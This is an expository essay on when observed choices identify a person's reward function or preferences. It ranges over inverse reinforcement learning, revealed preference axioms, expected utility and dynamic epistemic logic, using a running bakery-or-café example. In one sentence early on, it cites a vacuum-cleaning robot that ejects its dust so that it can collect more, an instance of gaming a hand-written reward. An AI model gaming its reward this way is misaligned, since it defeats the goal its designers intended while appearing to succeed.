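# Identifiability of a human's reward function from observed choices

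## What does it mean for choices to identify a reward function?

Identifiability is about how much we could ever learn from evidence about what produced it. For choices, the question is when watching someone choose is enough to work out what they want. Often it isn't, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A person who turns left at a junction every morning may love the bakery on the left or dislike the café on the right.

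Economists call the inference from choices to wants revealed preference. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the machine-learning version of the problem: given an agent's behaviour, find the reward function (the rule that scores what happens to the agent) that the agent is optimising. Nobody can read a human's or animal's reward function directly, so an observer has to infer it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) took up the simplest case, in which the behaviour is optimal, and began by describing the set of all reward functions that would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. This set can contain more than one reward function, so behaviour alone may not identify the one the agent is optimising.

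The problem matters for building machines because reinforcement learning trains a machine to maximise a reward that somebody has to specify. In chess this is easy, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that joins the economic and machine-learning literatures, points out that there is no equally obvious formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Formulas written by hand can also go wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so that it can collect more. One alternative is to infer the reward from behaviour, which has worked at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and whose recommendations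 improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Whether it matters that the inferred reward is the true one depends on how it will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a machine that only has to imitate a person can rely on a false account of the person's motives, as long as the imitation is accurate. An observer who wants to know what the person's motives are needs a true account. Skalse, in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, argues that imitation will not be enough in the long run, because it limits a machine to what people already know how to do, and that people will therefore end up giving AI systems reward functions to maximise in large, open-ended domains. One could doubt this forecast, but the worry about identification requires only the weaker claim that people will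 use inferred rewards in situations the original chooser never faced.

### The vocabulary, at one junction

Two words for the parties: the *chooser* is the person or agent who acts, and the *observer* is whoever infers what the chooser wants.

Suppose a person reaches a junction where the left path leads to a bakery and the right path leads to a café. From either shop, the person walks home and stays there. They get a reward of 1 for turning left, 0 for turning right, and 0 for everything afterwards.

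A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from better to worse, with no measure of how much better. At the junction, the ordering is "bakery above café".

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, action or transition (a step from one state to another by way of an action). Here it assigns 1 to the step from the junction to the bakery and 0 to the step from the junction to the café. These numbers contain more information than the ranking of the shops, which would be the same with 100 and 0.

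A *Markov decision process* is a model of choice over time. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the chooser got there. The walk has four states (junction, bakery, café, home), and each action always leads to the same next state. If the left-hand road flooded one day in ten and sent walkers to the café, going left would lead to the café with probability 0.1.

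A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always turn left" is a policy, and so is "turn left nine times in ten".

The *discounted return* is the total reward along a path, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step it lies in the future: R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, turning left returns 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and turning right returns 0. If the walk home from the café earned 1, turning right would return 0.9, still slightly less than turning left. When outcomes depend on chance, we assume the chooser wants a high return on average.

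The inference depends on the last term, the *behavioural model*, which is the observer's assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. The simplest is that the chooser always takes an action with the highest return, so a single right turn at the junction would rule out the rewards above. A less strict assumption is softmax choice, under which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance, so an occasional right turn is expected.

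According to Skalse, every method has to assume some link between the reward and the data, because no type of data shows a reward function directly. Even a statement like "I like the bakery" is evidence only if the observer assumes something about how people answer. The observer also needs assumptions about the chooser's situation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, lists what an observer must take as given before choices reveal any payoffs: how the world responds to actions, which options were open, what the chooser knew, and how random influences enter. If roadworks had closed the right-hand road, a left turn would be no evidence about the café.

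### When two rewards are indistinguishable

Skalse and Abate formally define how far behaviour identifies a reward function. They represent the behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the behaviour f(R). Two reward functions R and R′ are *indistinguishable* under f when f(R) = f(R′). The *ambiguity* that remains when the true reward is R is the set of all R′ with f(R′) = f(R). These sets divide the space of reward functions into non-overlapping groups. An observer can learn from behaviour which group contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

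A reward is *identified* exactly when its group has one member. It is *identified up to* a stated set of changes if the observer can say precisely how the members differ, for example only by a positive multiple. It is *partially identified* if unlimited data still leave more than one member. A reward identified only up to scale is therefore also partially identified, because its group still contains rewards that differ in scale.

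At the junction the group is easy to write down. Suppose the observer knows the map and the discount factor, and assumes that the chooser always picks the best action. Four rewards are unknown: b for turning left to the bakery, c for turning right to the café, and h and k for the walks home from the bakery and from the café. (Whatever happens at home cancels out, because the person arrives there at the same time by either route.) Turning left is then the only best action exactly when

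b + 0.9h > c + 0.9k.

Any four numbers that satisfy the inequality produce the same left turn. Here are some of them.

| What the chooser is like | b | c | h | k | Return, left | Return, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the bakery | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Likes the bakery a hundred times as much | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Dislikes both shops, the café more | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
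| Enjoys only the walk home from the bakery | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

These are quite different people. The ambiguity also depends on the behavioural model. An observer who could assume softmax choice could tell the first two rows apart, because the chooser with more at stake would pick the worse option less often.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so a chooser who cares about nothing could also turn left each morning. Whether that reward belongs in the group depends on what f returns when actions tie. If f(R) lists every best action, the constant reward gives "left or right", which differs from "left", so the observer can exclude it. If the observer assumes only that the chooser takes some best action, the constant reward stays in. Ng and Russell's set is permissive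 in this second way, since it includes every reward for which a given policy is optimal.

Rawat and Rust phrase the question as whether one can invert the mapping from reward to policy. Usually one cannot, because a policy contains fewer numbers than a reward function. With |S| states and |A| actions available in each, a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A reward for every pair of state and action contains |S||A| numbers. The observer is therefore short by |S| numbers, one per state, even when the discount factor and how the environment works are known. Potential shaping, which alters rewards state by state without changing the best behaviour, accounts for exactly this gap. If the observer must also infer what the chooser believes about the environment, the shortfall is far larger, because beliefs about where each action leads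 add a number for every combination of state, action and next state.

### Why more data may not help

Observing more choices solves only part of the problem, the statistical part of estimating f(R) from a limited sample. After ten left turns in a row, the observer cannot be sure that the person always turns left, because someone who turns left with probability 0.95 will produce ten in a row about 60 per cent of the time. Observing a thousand mornings would settle whether they do.

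Identification concerns what an observer could learn about the reward function with unlimited data. Even if the observer knows the policy exactly, all four rows of the table remain possible under perfect choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general point that, in a standard softmax-type model, rewards attached to states and actions can be determined only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes what can be recovered in the limit of infinite data, and leaves open how much a small data set contains. These results give an upper limit on what can be learned, and a real observer with forty mornings of notes will usually know less.

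A better algorithm cannot resolve the ambiguity that remains when several reward functions fit the same choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits the object's ambiguity. If two reward functions give the same policy, any procedure that takes only the policy as input gives the same output for both. A program that returns a single reward function from the observed choices has therefore picked it by a rule its programmer built in, such as a preference for simple rewards or a prior probability over them. To justify narrowing the group of candidates, the observer needs a different kind of observation or an extra assumption. All of this supposes that the observer correctly models how rewards lead to choices. An observer with a wrong model can end up with the wrong group of candidates altogether.

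### What an observer might need to know

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward consistent with the behaviour leads to the same answer to the observer's question. Skalse and colleagues formalise this with two functions, where f(R) is the behaviour that reward R produces and g(R) is what the observer wants to know about R. The behaviour is sufficient for the observer's purpose when f(R) = f(R′) always implies g(R) = g(R′). Sufficiency therefore depends on the observer's choice of g, and there are roughly four choices, which can be ordered from least to most demanding.

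The least demanding thing to identify is the best action at this junction. Turning left is best under every row of the table, so a robot running this person's errands there can act correctly without knowing which row is true.

The next goal is to predict the best action in a different environment. Suppose the town opens a third road that leads straight home, with reward 0. The chooser who likes the bakery still turns left, for a return of 1. The one who dislikes both shops now takes the new road, because 0 beats −1. That person had turned left only because the other shop was worse, and no choice at the old junction could have revealed this. Economists often face this problem. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time. Past behaviour alone is therefore little guide to what Danes would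 do under a lower tax, so researchers who wanted to predict this first had to estimate car owners' preferences.

A more ambitious goal is to identify how the person ranks outcomes, such as going to the bakery, going to the café and going straight home. A complete ranking determines the best action whenever each action has a certain result, but it may not when results depend on chance. Suppose the person prefers the bakery to the library and the library to the café, and can either go to the library or take a bus that is equally likely to go to the bakery or the café. If the bakery is worth 1 and the café 0, the bus is worth 0.5 on average. The bus is then the better choice if the library is worth 0.3 and the worse choice if it is worth 0.7, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

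This is why some observers need the numbers themselves. For choices under chance, it is enough to know them up to a zero point and a unit, as with temperature. An observer who wants to compare how much a new road benefits two people needs more, since their units may differ. The bus example also shows that the ranking of the four targets is only approximate. "Elsewhere" can mean one extra road or any environment, including gambles, and the second meaning requires more than the ordering does.

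### Three kinds of observation

Three formal accounts of the inference differ in what they treat as the observation.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour in a decision process, such as observed left turns or the policy behind them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presents it as the reverse of reinforcement learning, which produces behaviour from a reward function.

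Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design (IRD), which starts from a reward function and the environment a designer wrote it for. If the designer programs an errand robot with "bakery 1, café 0", the observer asks which intended rewards would have made that a sensible reward function to write for this junction.

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) is a family of logics that describe how knowledge and belief change in response to events. Here the event is that the person turned left. The observer starts with a range of possibilities about what the person wants and believes, and after seeing the turn, rules out those that do not fit or treats them as less plausible.

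## When do choices from menus determine a preference ordering?

In the simplest version of the problem, a person picks one option from a *menu*, meaning a known set of options, and time plays no role. Economists have studied this case since the 1930s. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats inverse reinforcement learning as a version of the same problem in which the person makes choices over time.

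### Consistency across menus

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on choices alone, without assumptions about satisfaction, which nobody can observe. If someone takes x when y was also on the menu, we say they have revealed a preference for x over y.

A single choice is never enough to test whether a person chooses according to a preference ordering. Van Benthem and van Eijck point out in *Game Theory, Logic and Rational Choice* that an observer can always make a left turn look rational by supposing that the person prefers whatever lies on the left. The hypothesis becomes testable when the same person chooses from several menus and the observer assumes that the person's preferences don't change.

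The basic test is the *weak axiom* of revealed preference, which requires that a person who chooses x from a menu containing y never chooses y from a menu containing x. Someone violates it if they pick the bakery when the bakery, library and café are all open, but pick the library when only the café is closed.

The *strong axiom* extends the test to chains of choices. If a person chooses x over y and y over z, they must never choose z over x, and the same goes for longer chains. Suppose someone chooses the bakery over the library, the library over the café, and the café over the bakery. No two of these choices conflict, so the weak axiom holds, but no ranking fits all three.

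The axioms agree if the observer also sees a choice from the menu of all three places, because whichever place the person picks, one of the earlier choices contradicts it. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states the general result that if the observer sees one choice from every possible menu, the choices fit a ranking exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom.

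Choices from pairs alone determine a preference ordering if and only if they satisfy the strong axiom. The observer knows which option the person takes from each pair, and because the axiom rules out cycles, these comparisons form a single order. Ten options make 45 pairs, far fewer than the 1,013 possible menus of two or more options.

### Counting the orderings

We label the bakery a, the library b and the café c. If there are no ties, a person can rank them in six ways. The table shows which rankings fit each of three sets of observations.

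| Ranking, best first | a from {a, b, c} | a from {a, b} | a from {a, b}, then b from {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | fits | fits | fits |
| a, c, b | fits | fits | – |
| b, a, c | – | – | – |
| b, c, a | – | – | – |
| c, a, b | – | fits | – |
| c, b, a | – | – | – |
| **Rankings left** | **2** | **3** | **1** |

Choosing a from {a, b, c} rules out more rankings than choosing it from a pair, because it shows that the person prefers a to both b and c. It leaves the order of b and c open, so the observer should offer {b, c} next. Offering {a, b} would add no information, since both remaining rankings put a above b.

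In the last column, the observer works out the whole ranking without seeing a choice between a and c. The observer assumes that preferences form a ranking, so the choices of a over b and b over c imply that a ranks above c. If the person had instead chosen c from {b, c}, two rankings would have remained (a, c, b and c, a, b), and the observer would have needed to offer {a, c} as well.

### What the ranking leaves out

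We counted six rankings by assuming that the person is never indifferent. If we allow ties, there are 13 possible rankings, and four of them fit the choices in the last column. In these four, a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c. Complete indifference, like the constant reward earlier, fits any choices, so an observer who sees only one pick per menu has to exclude it by assumption, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) note in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. Small payments can help show how strong a preference is. If ten pence is enough to send someone to the library instead of the bakery, they had at most a slight preference for the bakery.

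The observer also learns nothing directly about options that were never on a menu. If the town has a swimming pool that the person never had the chance to visit, the pool could rank anywhere from first to fourth when added to the other three options.

Strength of preference stays hidden too, since any numbers in the same order lead to the same choice from every menu.

### Choices among lotteries

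Choices between gambles can reveal some of this missing information. In the earlier bus example, where the bakery had utility 1 and the café 0, the right choice depended on the library's utility. To find it, the observer can offer a choice between the library for certain and a lottery that leads to the bakery with probability p and otherwise to the café. If the person takes the library at p = 0.5 but the lottery at p = 0.75, the library's utility is between 0.5 and 0.75. The observer can keep halving this interval until the person is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, the library's utility is 0.7.

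John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when this procedure works. The person's preferences among lotteries must satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** the comparisons contain no cycles.
- **Continuity:** if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
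- **Independence:** if the person prefers one lottery to another, they still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

The argument relies mostly on independence, which lets us replace each prize in a lottery with the bakery-or-café gamble that the person finds equally good. For example, an even chance of the library or the café becomes a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the bakery. Every lottery reduces this way to a chance of the best outcome. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and the person prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance.

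The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant, the expected utilities change in the same way and their order stays the same. So 15, 12 and 5 describe this person as well as 1, 0.7 and 0 do. The choices do determine that the difference in utility between café and library is 70 per cent of the difference between café and bakery. To get a single set of numbers, Chambers and colleagues require the utilities to add up to zero and their squares to add up to one.

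These utilities reflect the person's attitude to risk as well as how much they like each place. Somebody might have a utility of 0.7 for the library because they like it nearly as much as the bakery, or because they dislike gambling. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question the completeness axiom in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, because people may hold values that they have no common scale for. If such a person has to choose, the observer will record a preference that the person may not have.

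### How far finite data go

A shopper's menu is everything they could afford that week, not just a pair of options, and an observer sees their choices in only some weeks. In 1967, Sydney Afriat worked out what can be inferred from such records.

Suppose that in week t a shopper faces prices p_t and buys a basket x_t. The shopper could have bought any basket that cost no more, so x_t is at least as good as each of those. It is strictly better than any basket that cost less, because the shopper could have bought that basket and something extra. The purchases are consistent if no chain of "at least as good" comparisons ranks a basket at least as good as one that is strictly better than it. Economists call this condition the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*.

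Afriat's theorem is that a finite set of purchases satisfies the condition exactly when some utility function that increases in every good explains all of them. The proof constructs one. It finds a number U_t and a positive number λ_t for each week such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t).

The utility of any basket x is then the smallest value of U_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t) across the weeks. This function is always concave, meaning roughly that extra units add less and less utility. So if any increasing utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too. Nobody can therefore use such data to test whether the shopper's true utility is concave.

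Passing the test may reveal very little about a shopper's preferences. Say a shopper spends £5 each week. In the first week, bread costs £1 and coffee £2, and they buy three loaves and one coffee. In the second week the prices swap, and they buy one loaf and three coffees. Each basket would have cost £7 in the other week, so the shopper never had the chance to choose between them. Their choices are consistent, but we can't tell which basket they prefer.

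Choices can answer some questions even when they don't determine a preference ordering. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, show how to use only past choices, without knowing anyone's utilities, to check whether a division of goods could be efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert found conditions under which choices from a growing series of pairs determine a preference in the limit. The options offered must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer must eventually see a choice between every two of the options offered. Each preference that the observer considers possible must be *locally strict*, meaning that wherever x is at least as good as y, some option very close to x is strictly better than some option very close to y. This rules out thick bands of indifference. The set of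 these candidate preferences must also be *closed*, so that no series of candidates converges to something outside the set. Given these conditions and a technical one on the space of options, as the data grow, any candidates that fit them converge to the same preference. If the chooser's own preference is among the candidates, they converge to it.

An example shows why the set has to be closed. Suppose the options are amounts between 0 and 1, the person always wants more, and the observer never offers exactly 0. One candidate preference treats 0 as being as good as 1, with utility that drops steeply just above 0 and then rises steadily. This candidate fits every choice so far if the drop ends below the smallest amount offered. As the observer offers smaller amounts, they can move the drop closer to 0 and still believe that 0 is as good as 1.

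For ordinary goods, it is enough to assume that people want more of everything and that their preferences satisfy a mild form of transitivity. For lotteries, it is enough to assume that people maximize expected utility and are not indifferent among all lotteries. Even if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest choices converges to the true one, provided the person takes the better option more than half the time and exact ties almost never come up.

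A utility function can rank every option correctly and still assign the wrong utilities. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives the example of an observer who knows the preferences exactly but represents them with ever flatter utility functions. Each function ranks the options correctly, but in the limit every option has the same utility. For lotteries over money, the observer can prevent this by fixing the utility of the smallest amount at 0 and of the largest at 1.

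### When the menu itself matters

All these results assume that people rank two options the same way whatever else is on the menu. Amartya Sen thought that sensible people often don't. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

One of Sen's examples is a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would take an apple if there were two. The guest chooses nothing over an apple from the first menu and an apple over nothing from the second, which breaks the weak axiom even though the guest is not confused.

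We can remove the contradiction by treating taking the last apple and taking one of two apples as different options. I think this is right about the guest. But if any option can become a new option whenever the menu changes, no two choices can conflict, and we can't use what someone picks from one menu to predict what they would pick from another. The observer has to decide which differences matter to the guest, and needs to know something about manners to do so.

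Such menu effects aren't rare. In an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti (2008), they accounted for more of the irrational choices than cycles did.

An observer with the right model can still learn from choices that break the weak axiom. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who picks a holiday resort in two steps, first dropping any resort if another has more stars and a lower price, then choosing among the rest by a more complicated rule. Suppose this person picks c from {a, c} but a from {a, b, c}. An observer who knows the procedure can infer that b eliminated c in the first step, because adding b moved the choice from c to a rather than to b.

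### Choosing against one's own interest

Sen raised another objection in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. People sometimes act out of commitment, doing what they think is right even though they expect to be worse off. Their choices are then a poor guide to their interests.

Rubinstein and Salant describe a more extreme case, in which a person, through some mental fault, always picks whatever makes them least happy. This person's choices satisfy every axiom, but the ranking the observer recovers is the reverse of the true one, and observing more menus wouldn't correct it. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that the standard method also has problems when the act of choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. They combine choices with people's own reports of how they feel.

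Gul and Pesendorfer (2011), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend the standard method by limiting what it claims. They argue that economists use utility to summarise and predict choices, not to measure happiness, so evidence about happiness or the brain cannot refute the theory. On their view, a person whose choices make them unhappy is not a counterexample, because "prefers" means only "would choose".

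This works well enough for predicting what someone will pick, but economists also want to say which outcomes are better for people, and some of those comparisons never come up as choices. Rubinstein and Salant's example is a coordination game. Suppose two friends would both rather meet at the bakery than at the café, and would rather meet at the café than miss each other. Neither controls where the other goes, so neither ever chooses between the two meetings. Yet we would all say the bakery is the better place for them to meet. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, likewise argues that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

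In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as real states of mind. For Hausman, a preference is a person's overall comparison of the options, based on everything that matters to them, including their moral commitments. Someone who makes a sacrifice on principle therefore prefers to make it, even if it leaves them worse off. Preferences are evidence of what is good for people only when those people are well informed and pursuing their own good.

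*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises attempts to correct for people's mistakes by asking what they would have chosen if they had reasoned properly. It objects that these attempts assume each of us has an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell. If there is no such agent, there may be no complete ranking to find even after correcting for mistakes.

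Hausman's main objection to revealed preference is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so an observer can't infer what someone wants without assuming something about what they believe. For example, a guest may leave the last apple out of politeness, or because they think it is made of wax.

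## What does an observer learn from an action, according to dynamic epistemic logic?

To learn anything from the guest who leaves the last apple, an observer has to track both what the guest wants and what the guest believes about the apple. Logicians developed dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) for this kind of tracking. Most of their work is about knowledge and belief, so to learn about preferences from an action, we have to add an assumption about how people choose.

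### Possible worlds and announcements

A *possible world* is one way things might be, specified in every detail that matters to the question at hand. An *epistemic model* consists of a set W of worlds, a record of which basic facts are true in each, and a relation ~ for each agent, where w ~ v means that the agent cannot tell world w from world v. The agent *knows* a statement at w if the statement is true in every world the agent cannot tell from w.

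The simplest event is a *public announcement*, in which everybody hears a statement φ from a source they trust completely. Its effect is to delete the worlds where φ is false:

W after the announcement = {w in W : φ is true at w}.

The relation and the facts stay the same among the worlds that remain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) includes a well-known puzzle in which actions work like announcements. Three children have been playing in the mud, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says at least one forehead is muddy, and asks any child who knows whether their own is muddy to step forward. Nobody moves. He asks again, and some but not all step forward.

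Someone who watched this from behind, without seeing any foreheads, could work out who is muddy. There are eight possible combinations, and the father's statement rules out the one with no mud. If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean foreheads and step forward at once. Nobody did, which rules out three more combinations and leaves four. If all three were muddy, nobody would step forward the second time, because each child would see two muddy foreheads and still be unsure about their own. Two children did step forward then, so exactly those two are muddy.

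This works because the father's instruction connects what the children know to what they do. Nobody has given such an instruction to the person at our junction.

### What a left turn rules out

Most actions are too complex to model as announcements, since different onlookers may see different things. In 1998 the logicians Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced *event models* (also called action models) for such cases. An event model lists the events that might be happening and, for each agent, which of them that agent can't tell apart. It also gives each event e a *precondition*, pre(e), a statement that must be true for e to happen. Anyone who sees e can therefore infer that pre(e) was true.

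*Product update* combines the event model with the epistemic model. The new worlds are pairs of an old world and an event that could have happened there:

W′ = {(w, e) : pre(e) is true at w}

(w, e) ~ (v, f) exactly when w ~ v and e ~ f.

The second line means that an agent confuses two pairs only if they couldn't tell the worlds apart before and can't tell the events apart now. The basic facts carry over from the old world. Some versions, such as the one in *Learning Actions Models* (Bolander and Gierasimczuk, 2015), also give each event a *postcondition*, which lists the facts the event changes.

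Now suppose the observer doesn't know whether the person at the junction prefers the bakery or the café, or whether the person believes the café is open today. Everyone knows the bakery is open, and the person would rather visit the less preferred shop than find a locked door. We take the precondition of "turns left" to be that left is the best turn given what the person prefers and believes. Each world below is named by the preferred shop, followed by the belief about the café.

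| World | Prefers | Believes the café is | Best turn | Fits a left turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bakery/open | bakery | open | left | yes |
| bakery/closed | bakery | closed | left | yes |
| café/open | café | open | right | no |
| café/closed | café | closed | left | yes |

After the person turns left, three worlds remain possible. The observer now knows that the person prefers the bakery, thinks the café is closed, or both, but doesn't know which shop the person prefers. A right turn would have revealed both the preference and the belief, because it fits only café/open.

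The product update can also model an observer who sees an action only partly, for example through fog. Four worlds and two possible turns make eight pairs, of which four satisfy the preconditions, three with a left turn and one with a right turn. An observer who clearly sees a left turn considers only the three left-turn pairs possible. If the observer sees through the fog that the person turned but not which way, all four pairs remain possible and the observer learns nothing about the preference. They still know that somebody standing at the junction has learned more.

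The observer could identify the person's preference by learning that the person believed the café was open, because only bakery/open would remain. If the observer instead learned that the person believed it was closed, bakery/closed and café/closed would both remain, and the preference would be as uncertain as before.

Changing the belief is more reliable. The observer can show the person that the café is open and watch again the next morning. Showing them this is an event with the postcondition "the person believes the café is open". After it, the three surviving worlds are of two kinds, bakery/open and café/open, in which the person turns different ways. Whichever way the person turns, the observer learns which shop they prefer, provided the preference hasn't changed overnight.

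We have simplified by treating the person's belief as a basic fact. In a fuller model, the person would have their own relation between worlds, and whether the café is open would be a separate fact, so the person could be wrong about it.

### When the action is a surprise

Suppose a friend tells the observer that the person prefers the café and believes it is open. If the observer trusts the friend completely, only the café/open world remains. Then the person turns left. The precondition for turning left is false in the remaining world, so the update deletes that world too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent with no possible worlds left believes every statement, including contradictions, because believing a statement only requires that no possible world makes it false.

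To avoid this, the observer can treat the friend's remark as less than certain. Van Benthem, Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Toward a Theory of Play*, distinguish hard information, which is true and never needs revising, from soft information, which may turn out to be wrong. We can represent soft information by ranking the worlds from most to least plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds that they can't rule out. After hearing from the friend, the observer might have this ranking:

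1. café/open
2. café/closed
3. bakery/open
4. bakery/closed

The observer can also allow for slips. We add a second event, "turned left by mistake", which looks the same as a deliberate left turn but has the precondition that right was best. The observer considers it less plausible than a deliberate turn. To combine the two rankings, Baltag and Smets proposed the *action-priority update*, which compares the events first and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties. After the left turn, the observer's ranking is:

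1. café/closed, deliberate
2. bakery/open, deliberate
3. bakery/closed, deliberate
4. café/open, mistake

So the observer now believes that the person wanted to go to the café but thought it was closed. This belief involves no contradiction, and the observer can still return to café/open if later evidence favours it. But the conclusion about the preference came from the observer's initial ranking, not from the turn. If bakery/open had been second in that ranking, the same left turn would have led the observer to believe that the person prefers the bakery.

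What the observer learns also depends on how they revise the ranking. In this example the action-priority update has the same effect as a *radical upgrade*, which moves every world that fits the new information above every world that doesn't. A *conservative upgrade* moves only the most plausible fitting world to the top and leaves the rest in order, which gives café/closed, café/open, bakery/open, bakery/closed. Two observers who start with the same ranking and see the same action, but use different upgrades, believe the same thing at first. If both then learn for certain that the person had seen the café's lights on and believed it was open, the radical observer is left with bakery/open above café/open and concludes that the person prefers the bakery. The conservative observer has them the other way round and concludes that the person prefers the café and made a mistake.

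A ranking also can't record how much evidence supports each possibility. Suppose the person's preference and beliefs stay fixed, and they turn right on nine mornings and left on the tenth. The action-priority update gives the most recent event priority over all earlier ones, so if turns in either direction can be mistakes, the observer believes that the tenth turn was deliberate and the other nine were mistakes. After one more right turn, the observer would believe that the right turns were deliberate and the left turn was a mistake. To weigh nine mornings against one, the observer needs probabilities, which some versions of DEL include.

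### Being certain and being right

Even without surprises, an observer may reach the right conclusion without ever being sure of it. Gierasimczuk makes this precise in *Knowing One's Limits* (2010) by combining DEL with formal learning theory, in which a learner receives an endless stream of observations and guesses what produces them.

In *finite identification*, the learner makes a single guess, which must be right whichever hypothesis is true and in whatever order the observations arrive. The learner can then stop, certain of the answer. In *identification in the limit*, the learner may keep changing the guess but must eventually settle on the right one, possibly without ever knowing that it has done so.

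Suppose a person visits only shops they like, and eventually visits every shop they like. An observer knows that the person likes the bakery, but not whether they like the café. One visit to the café would show that they do. But if the person likes only the bakery, no number of bakery visits can prove it, because they might still go to the café tomorrow. An observer who guesses "only the bakery" until the person visits the café will always end up right, so the observer can identify the person's tastes in the limit. The observer can't identify them finitely, because that requires each hypothesis to have some finite set of observations that fits it and no other, and "only the bakery" has none.

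Three worlds remain possible after the observer sees the left turn. If the person's beliefs never change, the person turns left every morning in all three. The observations are then identical, so no learner can tell the worlds apart, even in the limit.

In DEL, finite identification means deleting worlds until only one hypothesis is left. For identification in the limit, the observer's guess is the most plausible remaining world, so the initial ranking matters again. If the observer starts out thinking that the person probably likes both shops, bakery visits will never contradict this, and the observer will keep believing it even if it is false. Gierasimczuk reports that, with a suitable initial ranking, an observer can learn everything that is learnable in the limit by deleting worlds or by radical upgrade, but not by conservative upgrade. Radical upgrade also works when the data contain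 finitely many errors, as long as later observations correct each one.

Whether learning is possible also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers possible. Suppose we record the prices, in whole pounds, at which a collector buys paintings, but not the offers they refuse. Assume they eventually buy at every price they are willing to pay. If every collector has a limit, we can guess that the limit is the highest price recorded so far, and we will eventually be right.

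Now suppose some collectors would pay any price. An argument Gierasimczuk gives for sets of numbers shows that no learner can succeed in every case. The prices paid rise by a pound at a time until the learner guesses "no limit". They then stay the same until the learner guesses that the current price is the limit, and then start rising again. If the learner eventually stops changing their mind, their final guess is wrong. If they never stop, the collector has no limit, but the learner never settles on that answer. The learner can succeed if refusals are also recorded, by guessing "no limit" until the first refusal and then one pound less than the lowest price refused.

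An observer may have to learn what the actions do as well as what the person wants. Bolander and Gierasimczuk study this for actions with fully visible effects and a finite number of basic facts. If an action always has the same result in the same circumstances, it is finitely identifiable, meaning the observer can be certain what it does after a finite number of observations. If the result can vary, the action is identifiable only in the limit. The observer eventually settles on the right answer but can't be certain of it, because a coin that has always landed heads may still land tails. An observer can be certain that the left-hand road always leads to the bakery only if they already know that each road always leads to the same place.

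### From wanting to doing

Standard DEL defines the update but not how preferences lead to actions. We added that link when we wrote the precondition "left is the best turn given what the person prefers and believes". If we had instead assumed that the person takes any road to a shop they believe is open, a left turn would have been possible in all four worlds, and we would have learned nothing from it.

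Van Benthem and colleagues treat rationality as a separate principle, that players don't make a move if they have another whose outcomes they prefer. When a move can lead to several outcomes, this could mean comparing the best outcome of each move, or calling a move better only if all its outcomes beat all those of the other. They conclude that every method for solving games includes assumptions about the players.

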